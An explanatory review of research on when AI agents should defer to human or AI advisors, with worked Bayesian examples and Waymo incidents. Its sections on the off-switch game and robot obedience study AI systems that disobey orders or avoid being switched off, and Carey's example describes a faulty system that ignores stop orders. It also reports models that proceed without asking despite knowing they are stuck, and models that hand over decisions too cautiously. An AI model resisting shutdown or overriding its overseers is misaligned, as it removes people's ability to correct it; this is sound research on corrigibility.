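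The agent's own chance of being right is also hardest to estimate in rare cases. Shaikh simulated this by giving some of the agent's failures the same warning signs as its successes. The system was right on 95.2% of tasks with no such failures, but on only 85.7% when 30% of failures looked like successes. The share of tasks the agent handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although the agent was no better at the tasks.

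*Calibration*, the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right, is not enough to prevent this. The small coding model solves 62% of its tasks, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 62% confidence every time, but it couldn't use that number to decide which tasks to hand over. Shaikh recommends a stricter measure, the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A constant 62% scores worse than an estimate that separates successes from failures.

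### An early success in breast screening

Medical screening is a good setting for estimating an advisor's accuracy, because hospitals keep years of clinicians' decisions and later find out who had the disease. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) used such records to build a system called CoDoC, and *Nature Medicine* published the work in July 2023. CoDoC takes a diagnostic AI's score for an image, estimates whether the AI or the clinicians do better on images with similar scores, and then either accepts the AI's verdict or leaves the image to the clinicians. It doesn't change the diagnostic AI, which may be a commercial product that a hospital isn't allowed to modify.

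The records contained 60,755 British mammograms, but the part used to fit CoDoC's rule had only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many cut-off scores fit the data equally well, and some would do badly on new patients. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates, so each one also draws on cases with similar scores. The researchers chose the amount of smoothing by testing different amounts on other cases.

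Dvijotham and colleagues then tested CoDoC on 25,856 women, of whom 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. They report that it found as many cancers as British double reading, with 25% fewer false positives and 66% less work for clinicians. The rounded rates they list, with 96.1% of healthy women correctly cleared by double reading and 96.9% by CoDoC, imply a drop in false positives closer to a fifth. Both methods missed about a third of the cancers, some of which may not have been visible at screening.

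For tuberculosis, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial systems for reading chest X-rays. With the other two, no rule based on the AI's score could have produced a significant improvement. A hospital would need to check whether such a rule could help with its own AI before building one.

All these tests used decisions that clinicians had made while reading every patient's images. In real use, clinicians would read only the images CoDoC leaves to them, and a different share of those would show cancer. The mammogram experiments by Evans and colleagues suggest that this difference alone could change how many cancers readers miss. The reader accuracy that CoDoC learned from old records may therefore not hold once it changes the readers' work.

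### Allowing for a tired advisor

The rules so far treat the advisor's accuracy as fixed. Mou and colleagues changed the asking score so that it also depends on the time and on whether the advisor's recent answers were right. They tested this on photographs of ten kinds of object, with simulated advisors whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real people who had labeled such pictures. The new score raised the system's accuracy by 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points over ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar when they replayed the three people's actual answers, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

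Nearly all the benefit came from knowing how the advisor's accuracy usually changes over time. Without any feedback on the advisor's answers, the system lost at most 0.36 points. A designer could therefore get most of the benefit of a more complicated system from a simple record of how accuracy changes over a shift. Feedback mattered more when the advisor's accuracy dropped unexpectedly.

On chest X-rays, the average score for telling sick from healthy patients rose from 0.792 to 0.837, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The practical gain is probably smaller, because Mou and colleagues exaggerated the simulated radiologist's fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

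The simulated advisors' accuracy depended only on the time, so rare cases were no harder for them than common ones. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can recognize an advisor who is weak on unusual cases. A designer should also watch what happens when the advisor seems tired, because the method then has the agent decide more cases alone, and nobody checks those decisions even if the agent's own judgment is poor that day.

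### Choosing among several advisors

When several advisors are available, the best rule is to ask the one most likely to be right on this case, provided it is at least as likely to be right as the agent. An extra advisor can do considerable harm during training, even though the agent can ignore it.

In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier together with simulated dog experts. Each expert was right 85% of the time on its own five breeds and 75% on other dogs, and guessed on everything else. One standard training method produced a system that was wrong on 45.8% of images with four experts and 66.6% with 20. The softmax loss described above did better, but its error rate still rose from 42.7% to 48.0%.

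This happens because, with several advisors, the loss adds a separate term for every advisor that was right on a training case, and each term takes share away from the right answer. Suppose the best answer has a 70% chance of being right and the next best has a 20% chance. With one advisor who is right 75% of the time, training pushes their shares toward 0.40 and 0.11. With 20 such advisors, it pushes them toward 0.044 and 0.013. The better answer still has the larger share, but the gap is so small that a network with limited data often confuses the two. This makes the agent's own answers worse, which makes the whole system perform worse.

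Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add a term for only one expert per case, the one with the highest current score among those who were right. This kept the error rate on the dog images at about 42% however many experts there were. It also helped with real human experts. On one set of medical images, going from two to eight experts raised the error rate from 15.2% to 16.7% with the usual softmax loss, but lowered it from 15.2% to 13.4% with the remedy. On another set, the error rate rose from 1.2% to 2.0% with the remedy, but reached 3.4% without it.

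Advisors also come and go, and an agent normally learns how good an advisor is only by asking it. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* handles both problems by sometimes choosing at random among the advisors and the agent's own possible answers. Under its assumptions, its average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule of the same simple type, but slowly, since halving the guaranteed gap takes about eight times as many cases. Random answers are acceptable for sorting pictures, but an agent that could fall into a trap should explore only by asking extra questions.

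### Whether current agents notice that they need help

All these rules assume that the agent can tell when it might be wrong. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models do this in practice in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed or obscured several necessary facts in each, 1,131 in total. For example, a task might ask for a count of "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The models could ask questions through a tool, which returned a missing fact if the question was about it and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant. A model passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

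| Model and type of task | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Missing facts it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4, databases | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
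| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The pass rates understate how well the models ask, because failing to ask about one missing fact is enough to fail a task. A model with an independent 61% chance of asking about each fact would ask about all four in a task only 14% of the time. The share of missing facts a model asks about is a fairer measure, but even the best model reached only 36% in programming. All three models have newer successors, which may do better.

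In 45% of one category of Claude's failures, Claude recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer without asking for help. The GPT models more often proceeded confidently from a wrong assumption. These failures would need different remedies, since a stronger instruction to ask might help Claude but not a model that doesn't notice the problem.

Asking everything in advance doesn't solve the problem either. In the database tasks, Claude asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could look at the databases, but 11% when it could only read the tasks. Most of the gaps became apparent only after work began.

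Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, by giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding a reward for the share of gaps it found. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. But the answers in this benchmark were always right, so training on it teaches a model to recognize when it lacks information but doesn't reward it for judging whether the advisor has that information.

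*Act or Escalate?* examined how sure eight models needed to be before they acted alone. Each model predicted a human decision, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, then either acted on its prediction or handed the decision to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told the models how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases and estimated the accuracy at which each model handed over half of its decisions. This was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, were so cautious that the estimate was above 100%. None of these levels is wrong in itself, because the models hadn't been told how bad an error or a request would be. But the differences mean that a designer who replaces one model with another may unintentionally change how often the agent asks.

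The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, with estimates that were too high in 66% of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 points too low on some loan decisions and up to 27 points too high on some decisions about toxic comments.

When the penalty for an error was four times the penalty for a request, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time. Stating the penalties raised this to 76%, and also letting the model reason for longer raised it to 87%. For a small Qwen model, neither change alone helped much, but together they raised accuracy from 62% to 79%. Training the Qwen model on worked examples of the calculation raised its accuracy to nearly 100%, even on a kind of decision that was not in the training examples.

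That success depended on the researchers telling the model how likely its prediction was to be right. The model had learned to apply Chow's rule but not to estimate this probability itself. Without the researchers' figure, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and then did the arithmetic correctly. At the same cost ratio of four, its choices were right only 48% to 68% of the time.

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) tested agents that act in a sequence of steps. Their benchmark, YRC-Bench, has 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot arms. An agent trains on one set of tasks without help and then faces unfamiliar ones, where at every step it can give control to an expert in exchange for a penalty. Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control and trained more than 2,600 asking rules.

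No method came first in more than three environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen frequency, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Simple measures of the agent's confidence did significantly better than a neural network trained to detect unfamiliar situations in 10 environments. Rules trained directly on the test tasks with the expert present did substantially better than these methods in 10 environments, so there is still much room for improvement.

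Random asking may have done so well because most of the benchmark's experts trained on the tasks where the agent needs help, and the rest follow rules written for those tasks. How often the agent asks can matter more than when if the advisor is good everywhere, but random requests to an advisor who is weak on the hardest tasks would waste fees on cases the advisor can't solve. The scores are also averages over many episodes, so a rule that fails to ask in the one situation where an error is irreversible would barely lower them.

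Danesh and colleagues found a practical way to choose an asking rule before deployment. They trained a deliberately weakened copy of the agent on fewer tasks and used the full agent as a stand-in for the expert. The asking rule that worked best for this pair usually worked nearly as well on the real test as the best available rule. The stand-in has mastered every task used in this simulation, so a designer who suspects that the real advisor is weak on rare cases should weaken the stand-in on those cases too.

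## Using an answer that may be wrong

The asking rules in the previous section assume that the agent does whatever the advisor says. The agent could instead treat the answer as evidence, update its beliefs, and choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The difference between these approaches matters most when the advisor permits a dangerous action.

### Weighing a "No"

Suppose a car like the one in Austin is 90% sure that a school bus's signals are active, and its assistant says "No". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that the signals are active after all:

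P(active | "No") = 0.9 · P("No" | active) / (0.9 · P("No" | active) + 0.1 · P("No" | inactive)).

A car is 90% sure that the signals are on, but the assistant says they are off. If the assistant is right 99% of the time, whether the signals are on or off, the probability that they are on falls to 0.009/0.108, or about 8%. If the assistant is right in only 70% of cases like this one, the probability is 0.27/0.34, or 79%. A car that always obeys the assistant would drive on in both cases.

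If wrongly passing the bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily, passing is worthwhile only when the chance of active signals is below about 1 in 1,000, so the car should wait in both cases. For a single "No" to justify passing, the assistant would have to be wrong on fewer than one in 9,000 such cases. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 27,000 cases without an error.

So the car gains nothing by asking this assistant this question, since the car will wait whatever the answer is. Before asking, an agent should check whether any possible answer would change what it does.

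The accuracy in this calculation has to be the assistant's accuracy on cases where the car is 90% sure that the signals are active. For a question with two possible answers, the rescue and spoil rates on such cases provide it. If the agent has a chance b of being right, its chance of being right after the advisor disagrees is

b(1 − q1) / (b(1 − q1) + (1 − b)q0).

The made-up advisor from earlier sections had a spoil rate of 35% and a rescue rate of 30% on requests. At those rates, the advisor's disagreement would raise the car's confidence from 90% to 91%, because this advisor is slightly more likely to contradict a right answer than a wrong one.

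A "Yes" and a "No" from the same person can also differ in how much evidence they provide. People who rarely encounter a danger tend to miss it but seldom raise false alarms. Suppose an assistant misses 30% of active signals and reports 2% of inactive ones as active. A "Yes" multiplies the odds that a signal is active by 35 (0.70/0.02), while a "No" divides them by only about 3 (0.98/0.30).

### How language models weigh advice

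An agent built on a language model could try to do this weighing itself. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, tested how well models do this. They asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city, then told them another model's answer and accuracy. The other model didn't exist, so the researchers could set both freely.

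Google's Gemma 3 12B lost about 2.6 times as much confidence as Bayes' rule warranted when the advice contradicted its first answer. When the advice agreed, its confidence changed by about the right amount. Even when the advisor's stated accuracy was 50%, no better than a coin flip, Gemma usually switched to the opposite answer unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

Those results come from trials that hid Gemma's first answer from it. After contrary advice, Gemma gave up its first answer in 85% of cases when the answer was hidden, but in only 39% when it was visible. Whether an agent follows its advisor could therefore depend on something irrelevant, such as whether its first answer is still in the transcript. GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies, but newer models may do better.

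A designer can have the agent record its confidence before it asks, then use ordinary code to update that confidence with Bayes' rule and the advisor's measured error rates. This avoids relying on the model to weigh the answer itself. The result is only as good as the agent's calibration, but the designer can inspect each number.

### Correcting predictable errors

An advisor that keeps making the same error can still be useful if the agent corrects for it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that follows day-to-day changes well but always forecasts too high. Suppose its forecasts are 3 degrees too high, plus a random error of about 1 degree, so the average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. Suppose also that the agent's own forecasts have an average squared error of 4, and that each request adds a penalty of 0.5. If the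 agent asks and uses the answers unchanged, its total loss is 10.5, which is worse than not asking. If it subtracts 3 from every answer, the squared error falls to 1 and the total loss to 1.5, which is better than not asking.

In the method that Montreuil and colleagues propose, the agent starts each round with its own prediction h. It can use h, or it can choose an advisor and fix a correction formula Δ before it sees the advisor's answer M. Its final prediction is then

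M + Δ(M − h).

The correction, Δ, depends on how far the advisor's answer is from the agent's own, and is a cubic polynomial in the experiments. The agent fits one formula to each advisor's past answers and another to the past answers of all advisors together. The shared formula helps with new advisors. The agent combines the two formulas according to how well each has worked for that advisor.

Early corrections are poor, so a useful advisor can look worthless at first. The correction improves only with answers the agent requests, so an agent that gives up on the advisor will never learn that it was useful. The algorithm therefore favors advisors whose value after correction is still uncertain and limits how much uncertain early results can affect its estimates.

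Montreuil and colleagues prove a limit on the agent's extra loss while it learns, compared with an ideal decision-maker. The ideal decision-maker knows all the relevant probabilities but, like the agent, must choose the advisor and the correction before seeing the answer. Over T rounds, the extra loss grows no faster than √T · log(T + 1), so the average extra loss per round shrinks toward zero.

The proof has demanding assumptions. The agent must learn the true outcome in every round, whether or not it asked for advice, and asking must not affect that outcome. Errors must stay within known limits. For each advisor, one fixed rule must link the situation to the best correction, even if the advisor has been away and come back. The expected errors, with and without advice, must be linear functions of things the agent can observe. The first two assumptions suit weather forecasting, but they fit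 less well when a car waits behind a bus and never learns whether the bus's signals were on.

In tests on one synthetic data stream and three that used real weather data, the method's total cost, including fees, was about 2% to 7% lower than that of the best of seven methods that use answers unchanged. Most of this gain probably comes from the corrections, because a simpler rule for choosing advisors did equally well on three of the four streams when Montreuil and colleagues gave it the same corrections. The advisors were simulated sensors and forecasting programs, so the tests don't show whether human errors are regular enough to correct in this way.

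### Corrections that fail on rare cases

Suppose the weather model is 3 degrees too high on ordinary days but 5 degrees too low in heatwaves, which occur on one day in 200. An agent that learns a single correction from all these days will subtract almost 3 degrees. Its heatwave forecasts will then be about 8 degrees too low, and their squared error will rise from 25 to about 64, ignoring random error. The average squared error over all days will still fall by nearly 9, so the correction will look very successful to anyone who checks only the average.

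A more flexible formula helps only if the agent can recognize heatwaves in advance and has seen enough of them. Assuming that each advisor follows one fixed rule hides this problem, because if the same rule holds in every situation, the agent can learn it from the common ones.

If a remote assistant often wrongly reports active signals on parked buses, the agent could learn to discount "Yes", even when a truck hides most of a real stop arm. A designer can reduce this risk by allowing learned corrections only to make the agent more cautious until the assistant has answered enough test cases of the dangerous kind.

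### Using what the advisor knows

The agent can also ask the advisor for facts instead of a verdict, then decide for itself. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, call this *learning to ask*. They train one model to decide alone and a second to decide with the advisor's information as an extra input. The agent asks when it expects the second model to reduce the error by more than a threshold set to keep requests within a budget.

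A simple example shows why giving a model information from both sources can be more accurate than any choice between their two answers. Suppose a car can see whether a vehicle's lights are flashing but can't tell whether it is a school bus. The assistant knows from a bus-tracking app whether it is a school bus but can't see the lights. If all four combinations are equally likely, each of them has to guess one fact and gets the full description right half the time. A rule that uses the car's information to decide whose description to accept is also right half the time. A model that receives both facts is always right.

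The ceiling from the section on measurement doesn't apply here because, as Chen makes clear, it covers only methods that select one of the existing answers. Combining two wrong answers can still produce the right one.

Pugnana and colleagues tested the idea on about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three physicians. The task was to predict whether the patient was healthy. Learning to ask did no better than learning to defer when the extra input was only a simulated physician's verdict, but accuracy improved by up to about 5% when the input was the share of physicians who had reported each condition.

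Part of that improvement may come from having more physicians, since the shares combine several opinions and the bare verdict imitates one. The combined system beat both the physician and the machine only when it asked about at least 95% of cases, so it is poorly suited to an agent that is supposed to ask rarely. Still, the comparison suggests that it is worth recording an advisor's doubts, which a one-word answer leaves out.

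Like a learned correction, the second model can carry trust that the advisor earned on ordinary cases over to rare ones.

### When a second advisor helps

If one "No" isn't enough to justify passing the bus, the car could ask another assistant. How much a second "No" adds depends on whether they make the same mistakes. The table shows the chance that the signals are active after "No" answers, starting from the car's initial estimate of 90%. The figures are for assistants that are equally accurate and err equally often in both directions, and they use the formula for joint errors from Gorbett and colleagues.

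| Who has said "No" | Assistants right 99% of the time | Assistants right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 8.3% | 79% |
| Two, with all errors shared | 8.3% | 79% |
| Two, with error correlation 0.4 | 3.6% | 73% |
| Two, with error correlation 0.1 | 1.0% | 66% |
| Two, with independent errors | 0.09% | 62% |

Two excellent assistants with independent errors would just meet the risk limit of 1 in 1,000. If their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, the risk is ten times the limit, and Shi and colleagues measured a correlation close to 0.4 between human committees and AI models. If each assistant is right 70% of the time, passing is worthwhile only after 11 independent "No" answers in a row.

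Correlation also limits how many errors a second opinion can expose. Gorbett and colleagues calculate the share of the better source's errors on which the other source disagrees. For error rates of 5% and 10%, their formula gives a share of 90% when the errors are independent and 38% when their correlation is 0.4. Adding more AI models may not help much. They cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models contained only about two votes' worth of independent information.

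When advisors disagree, the agent also has to decide whom to believe. Chen tried four ways of predicting which of 15 models would be right on a question. The best achieved 9% of the possible gain over always using the strongest model, with a margin of error that included zero. Two did worse than the strongest model alone. The fourth, a language model given a summary of each model's strengths, picked the strongest model every time. Chen's explanation is that a question's wording contains little information about which model will get it right.

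A second advisor is most useful when it has a different source of information from the first, such as a live feed of the bus's own signals.

### Permission needs more support than a warning

With these stakes, a car that is 90% sure the signals are active should drive on only if an almost perfect advisor says they are inactive, but a mediocre advisor's warning is enough to stop a car that is nearly certain the road is clear. Suppose the car puts the chance of active signals at 0.05%, low enough to drive on, and an advisor who is right 70% of the time says they are active. The chance rises to about 0.12%, which is over the limit, so the car should stop.

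The same reasoning applies to combining two advisors. Suppose each misses 30% of active signals and raises a false alarm on 2% of inactive ones, and their errors are independent. If the car waits whenever either advisor reports active signals, it misses 9% of active signals and waits needlessly at about 4% of inactive ones. If it waits only when both report them, it misses 51%. Even if their errors have a correlation of 0.4, waiting when either advisor reports active signals reduces the misses from 30% to about 17%.

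All this depends on waiting doing little harm. If a car has stopped on a railway crossing, the system driving it should require strong evidence before staying there, and should accept advice to drive on weaker evidence.

### The case for deferring to an imperfect human

An agent that weighs advice will sometimes disobey. Most AI safety research on whether it should do so uses a model of shutdown. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that is trying to help a human but is unsure what the human wants. The robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to decide whether to allow it.

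Suppose a robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting for the human to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average if the human always knows whether the action would do harm, because the human then blocks it whenever it would. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both benefit and harm.

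Human errors weaken the case for waiting. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability r, waiting is worth 8 − 12r, which is better than acting as long as r is below one third. The human has to be more reliable when the robot is more certain. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only if r is below about 4%. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a related result, that a robot facing an imperfectly rational human will keep deferring only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

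Sometimes a system clearly should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

The human in the model is a poor match for an advisor on rare cases, though, because the model's formula makes errors less likely as more is at stake. With one setting of the formula, the human would wrongly allow an action worth −2 about 45% of the time but one worth −20 only 12% of the time. Radiologists who miss a rare cancer, or an assistant who overlooks a stop arm, don't know that the stakes are high, so their errors may be just as common when the harm is greatest.

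Deferring can also be a mistake when the human is perfectly rational but lacks some of the agent's information. In an example by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. Each combination is equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

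| | Code for old system | Code for new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes only on the new system, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. But if the assistant could tell the human which kind of code it has, the human could choose correctly every time, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can leave the decision to a rational human without lowering the expected payoff. So when an agent seems to have good reason to bypass its advisor, the problem may be that its requests leave out information the advisor needs.

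However, Garber and colleagues found cases where giving the human more but still incomplete information, or allowing a limited exchange of messages, makes it optimal for the agent to defer less often.

### When the agent is wrong about its advisor

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) seems to make the strongest case for disobedience. In its model, a human gives a robot orders that are usually but not always the best ones, and the robot uses them to infer what the human wants. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, the robot does better by sometimes acting on its own estimate of what the human wants.

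That proof assumes the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left out some of the features the human cared about. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than one that always obeyed. For example, a car that models its owner's preference for speed and comfort but has no feature for school buses would treat an order to stop for one as a human error. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still outperformed blind obedience.

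An overconfident agent makes a similar mistake in the off-switch game. Suppose the robot believes the action has a 98% chance of being good, the true chance is 80%, and the human errs 10% of the time. The robot acts alone and gets 4 on average, but it would have averaged 6.8 by waiting for the human.

Milli and colleagues suggest a test for features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and records whether its model would have led it to do the same. With the estimation method they recommend, a robot with a good model should almost always agree with the first order it receives. If it often disagrees, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. The test can miss a feature that matters only in rare situations, because those situations are unlikely to come up during the trial period; a car, for example, could pass without ever meeting a school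 bus.

Neither obedience nor independent judgment is reliable on rare cases, so it makes sense to treat orders to stop differently from permission to proceed. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows why with a system that has a 10% chance of a programming error in its goals. In half of the faulty cases, the system ignores an order to stop and causes a loss of 50. Averaged over all cases, that is a loss of 2.5, and the system can gain at most 2, so no instructions can make it worth running. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the stop order, the human can achieve an average payoff of 0.9.

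The hard-coded rule works because it doesn't depend on the agent's estimates of its advisor or its goals, which may be wrong. But if a faulty agent can avoid situations where a human can stop it, it will, and the large losses return. The designer therefore also has to prevent the agent from controlling when a human can stop it.

The agent can still treat permission as evidence and decline to act on it. A wrong refusal usually causes a delay, during which the agent can ask someone else. In Austin, a car built this way would have had to obey an order to stay put, but it could also have stayed put after a "No".

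## Acting when no good advice is available

The earlier rules for when to ask compare asking with acting alone, so they can recommend asking a poor advisor because the agent would do even worse alone. To reject both options, the agent needs a fallback action, such as stopping.

### Adding the fallback to the comparison

Suppose an error costs L = 100, a request costs a fee γ = 5, and the fallback costs F = 20, which includes the cost of leaving the task undone. The agent has a chance b of being right. For the advisor, we can use the rates measured for the larger coding model, q0 = 0.557 and q1 = 0.963. The expected costs are:

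- Acting alone: (1 − b)L
- Asking and following the answer: γ + L[(1 − b)(1 − q0) + b(1 − q1)]
- Falling back: F

At b = 0.3, acting has an expected loss of 70. Asking has an expected loss of 5 + 100(0.7 × 0.443 + 0.3 × 0.037), or about 37, and falling back has one of 20. A rule that ignored the fallback would have the agent ask, with nearly twice the expected loss of falling back.

The best choice depends on how bad it is to stop:

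| Cost of the fallback | Fall back if b is | Ask if b is | Act alone if b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | below 0.95 | never | above 0.95 |
| 20 | below 0.72 | 0.72 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 40 | below 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.85 | above 0.85 |
| 60 | never | below 0.85 | above 0.85 |

This agent should never ask for advice when stopping has almost no downside, but when stopping is dangerous, it should ask even if it has almost no idea what to do.

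The advisor's quality determines how high the fallback cost F must be before asking can be the best of the three options. If b* is the confidence below which asking beats acting alone, F must be greater than L(1 − b*). For the coding model, that threshold is about 15. For the made-up advisor with a rescue rate of 30% and a spoil rate of 35%, it is about 62, so asking such a weak advisor is worthwhile only when stopping is more than 60% as bad as an error.

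### What makes a stop safe

Engineers of automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback a *minimal risk condition*. SAE International, an engineering body, defines it in its standard J3016 as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a vehicle can't or shouldn't continue its trip. Reaching this state can be the driver's job in a car that needs a human driver on standby, but a robotaxi has to do it alone. Depending on the situation, it might stop in its lane, pull over to the side or drive back to a depot. Examples include the stops that companies told Senator Markey their vehicles make when they lose their connection.

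The word "minimal" refers to the risk of a crash, but a stationary car can do harm without hitting anything. An empty car waiting behind a school bus delays a few people by a minute, but if it stopped somewhere else it could block the only route to a hospital. Harm can also grow with time, so a stop that is harmless for ten seconds may be serious after ten minutes.

A software agent has the same problem if it halts halfway through moving a customer database, because it may leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. Its safe fallback is probably to restore the old system, which it can do only if it made a copy before it began.

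The agent may also misjudge the loss from stopping in a rare situation. Suppose stopping causes a loss of 20 in normal traffic but 1,000 if it blocks an ambulance. If an ambulance is coming with probability p, the expected loss from stopping is 20 + 980p. In the example with b = 0.3, asking becomes better than stopping once p exceeds about 1.7%, if the answer comes at once. A car that fails to recognize a siren would still assume a loss of 20.

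### The blocked ambulance in Austin

The first emergency call about a mass shooting on West Sixth Street in Austin came at 1:58 am on 1 March 2026. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, an emergency services commander told a city hearing covered by the Austin Chronicle. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* reports that the car had been attempting a U-turn. A police officer scanned a QR code on its side to reach Waymo's staff, got in after about 30 seconds, and drove it into a parking garage. Waymo says the episode took under three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and city officials said the delay did not affect patient care.

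The evidence doesn't support calling this a failure of remote assistance. Waymo's staff helped the officer once he contacted them, but we don't know whether the car had requested help before then. It may have sent a request and been waiting for a response, or it may still have been trying to finish the turn.

A second blockage that night suggests that what was missing was a request for help. Firefighters found four or five Waymo cars at Sixth and Guadalupe with ambulances backing up behind them. Police and firefighters spent several minutes trying and failing to wave the cars through. The cars moved after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance. The advisors apparently could solve the problem, but people outside the cars had to alert them to it.

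Even without knowing what the cars had asked, a designer can conclude that the agent shouldn't be the only one able to start a request, because it may not notice that its fallback is doing harm. A siren behind a stationary car, or an officer waving at it, could automatically trigger a request to an assistant.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

A car that stops in a fast lane risks being hit from behind, so a self-driving car that can't interpret the road has fewer good options on a freeway than on a city street. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones.

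According to Waymo's filing, the driving system failed to recognize the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second possibility matters for designing fallbacks, because a maneuver that avoids one danger can take the car into another. Waymo changed the software and made more remote assistance available for cars that entered a construction zone. It began resuming freeway rides on 25 June.

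Waymo's cars continued to enter closed lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In a separate incident, a car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. It cited repeated entries into active construction zones, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), and the attempt to pass the police also contributed. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Neither the DMV's stated reason nor Waymo's explanation of the spring incidents involves a wrong or late answer from a remote assistant.

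More assistants would probably not have prevented most of these entries. A car that doesn't recognize a construction zone won't request help with it, and the extra assistance added in June was for cars already inside one. Keeping the cars off freeways works whether or not they recognize the danger.

### A power cut that made many cars ask at once

Delays in remote assistance added to congestion on already overloaded streets during the San Francisco power cut of Saturday 20 December 2025, which affected nearly a third of the city and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but "the outage created a concentrated spike in these requests", which led to a backlog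 and delayed some answers.

Waymo paused its service and had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves. At the state regulator's hearing in January, a company representative said stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports. The company did not say then how many cars had stalled.

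Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". But the software and its operational management are hard to separate, because the software's rule for when to request help created the load that the operation couldn't handle.

On an ordinary day, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as a double-parked van or a faded lane marking, so the total number of requests is fairly steady. A power cut gives hundreds of cars the same reason to request help at the same time. Because the cars run much the same software, a scene that triggers a request from one is likely to trigger requests from the others.

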